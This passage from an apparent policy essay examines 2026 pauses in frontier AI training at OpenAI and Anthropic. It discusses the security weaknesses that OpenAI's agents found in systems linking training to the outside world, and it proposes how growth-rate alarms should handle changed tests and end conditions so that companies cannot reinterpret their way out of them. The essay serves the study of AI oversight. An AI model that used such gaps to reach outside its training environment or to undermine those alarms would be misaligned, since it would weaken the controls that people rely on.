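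The September pause ended on 1 October, according to The Insider, and the models no longer had internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had set its own AI agents to look for weaknesses, and that they found some in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. Incidents have an advantage over growth rates as triggers because engineers can learn from an incident what to repair, which they can't learn from an estimate that progress has doubled. But an incident is a very late warning, because something has already gone wrong.

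OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) opens by noting that capabilities are "rapidly accelerating" and that the company's ability to understand and secure its models must stay ahead, but it gives no rate of capability growth at which OpenAI would stop.

Anthropic delayed training after deciding that its security and alignment were not good enough for the next generation of models, which is neither an incident nor a level trigger. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the company moved the work from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the move.

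Anthropic's growth-rate trigger probably didn't cause the delay either. Anthropic disclosed the delay in a stock-market filing on 26 October, as Tech Trenches points out, and didn't announce that it had met the threshold until 10 November, so the announcement can't have caused the delay. But Anthropic had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so the same evidence may have influenced both the delay and the announcement. The 14-day wait is the closest thing to a response to acceleration, since it came three weeks after the announcement and restricts the use of AI in research. Amodei presents it as a voluntary step towards future legislation.

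Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough, but the blog's author believes something really was delayed because a false filing would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later training stages anyway. According to UA.News, smaller research runs continued during the delay and will recover part of the lost time. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has argued a coordinated pause would need a credible way to show that laboratories had slowed.

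### Fixed rules and room for judgement

The events of 2026 are the best argument for letting developers keep some discretion. No framework had predicted the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI would have responded badly if it had waited for a growth-rate trigger to fire. Anthropic raised its standards before announcing that any threshold required it to.

Developers also worry about stopping alone. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that if a company thinks AI has, for example, an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, stopping alone makes the outcome worse. In the cost-loss rule, this lowers L, because a lone halt prevents less harm than a joint one. The argument is valid, but every company can make it about its rivals, and each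 chooses its own percentages.

Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find that out. A trigger with fixed rules would partly answer this, and could still leave the company free to act earlier or respond more strongly. The rules need to be firmest on whether an alarm has gone off and when it ends, because a company under commercial pressure gains most from reinterpreting the evidence at those points.

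An early-warning trigger needs a rule for changes in the test method. When testers replace their tasks, they could calculate the growth rate with both the old and new versions for a set period. An alarm under the old version would stand until an outside reviewer had examined the difference between the two results. Otherwise, a company could cancel an alarm by switching to a better test that happened to give a lower growth rate.

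Ending an alarm should take more evidence than starting one. If an alarm starts and ends at a ratio of 2, an estimate that hovers around 2 will switch it on and off with each new model. A developer could instead start the alarm at 2 and end it only when the estimate is below 1.5 for two record-setting models in a row.

A pause can lower the measured growth rate and so appear to justify ending the pause, even though research may be going as fast as before. If a six-week delay stretches the gap between two models from six months to almost seven and a half, the measured rate falls by nearly a fifth. To avoid this error, the reviewer would have to leave the paused weeks out of the calculation or end the alarm only once the safeguards were ready.
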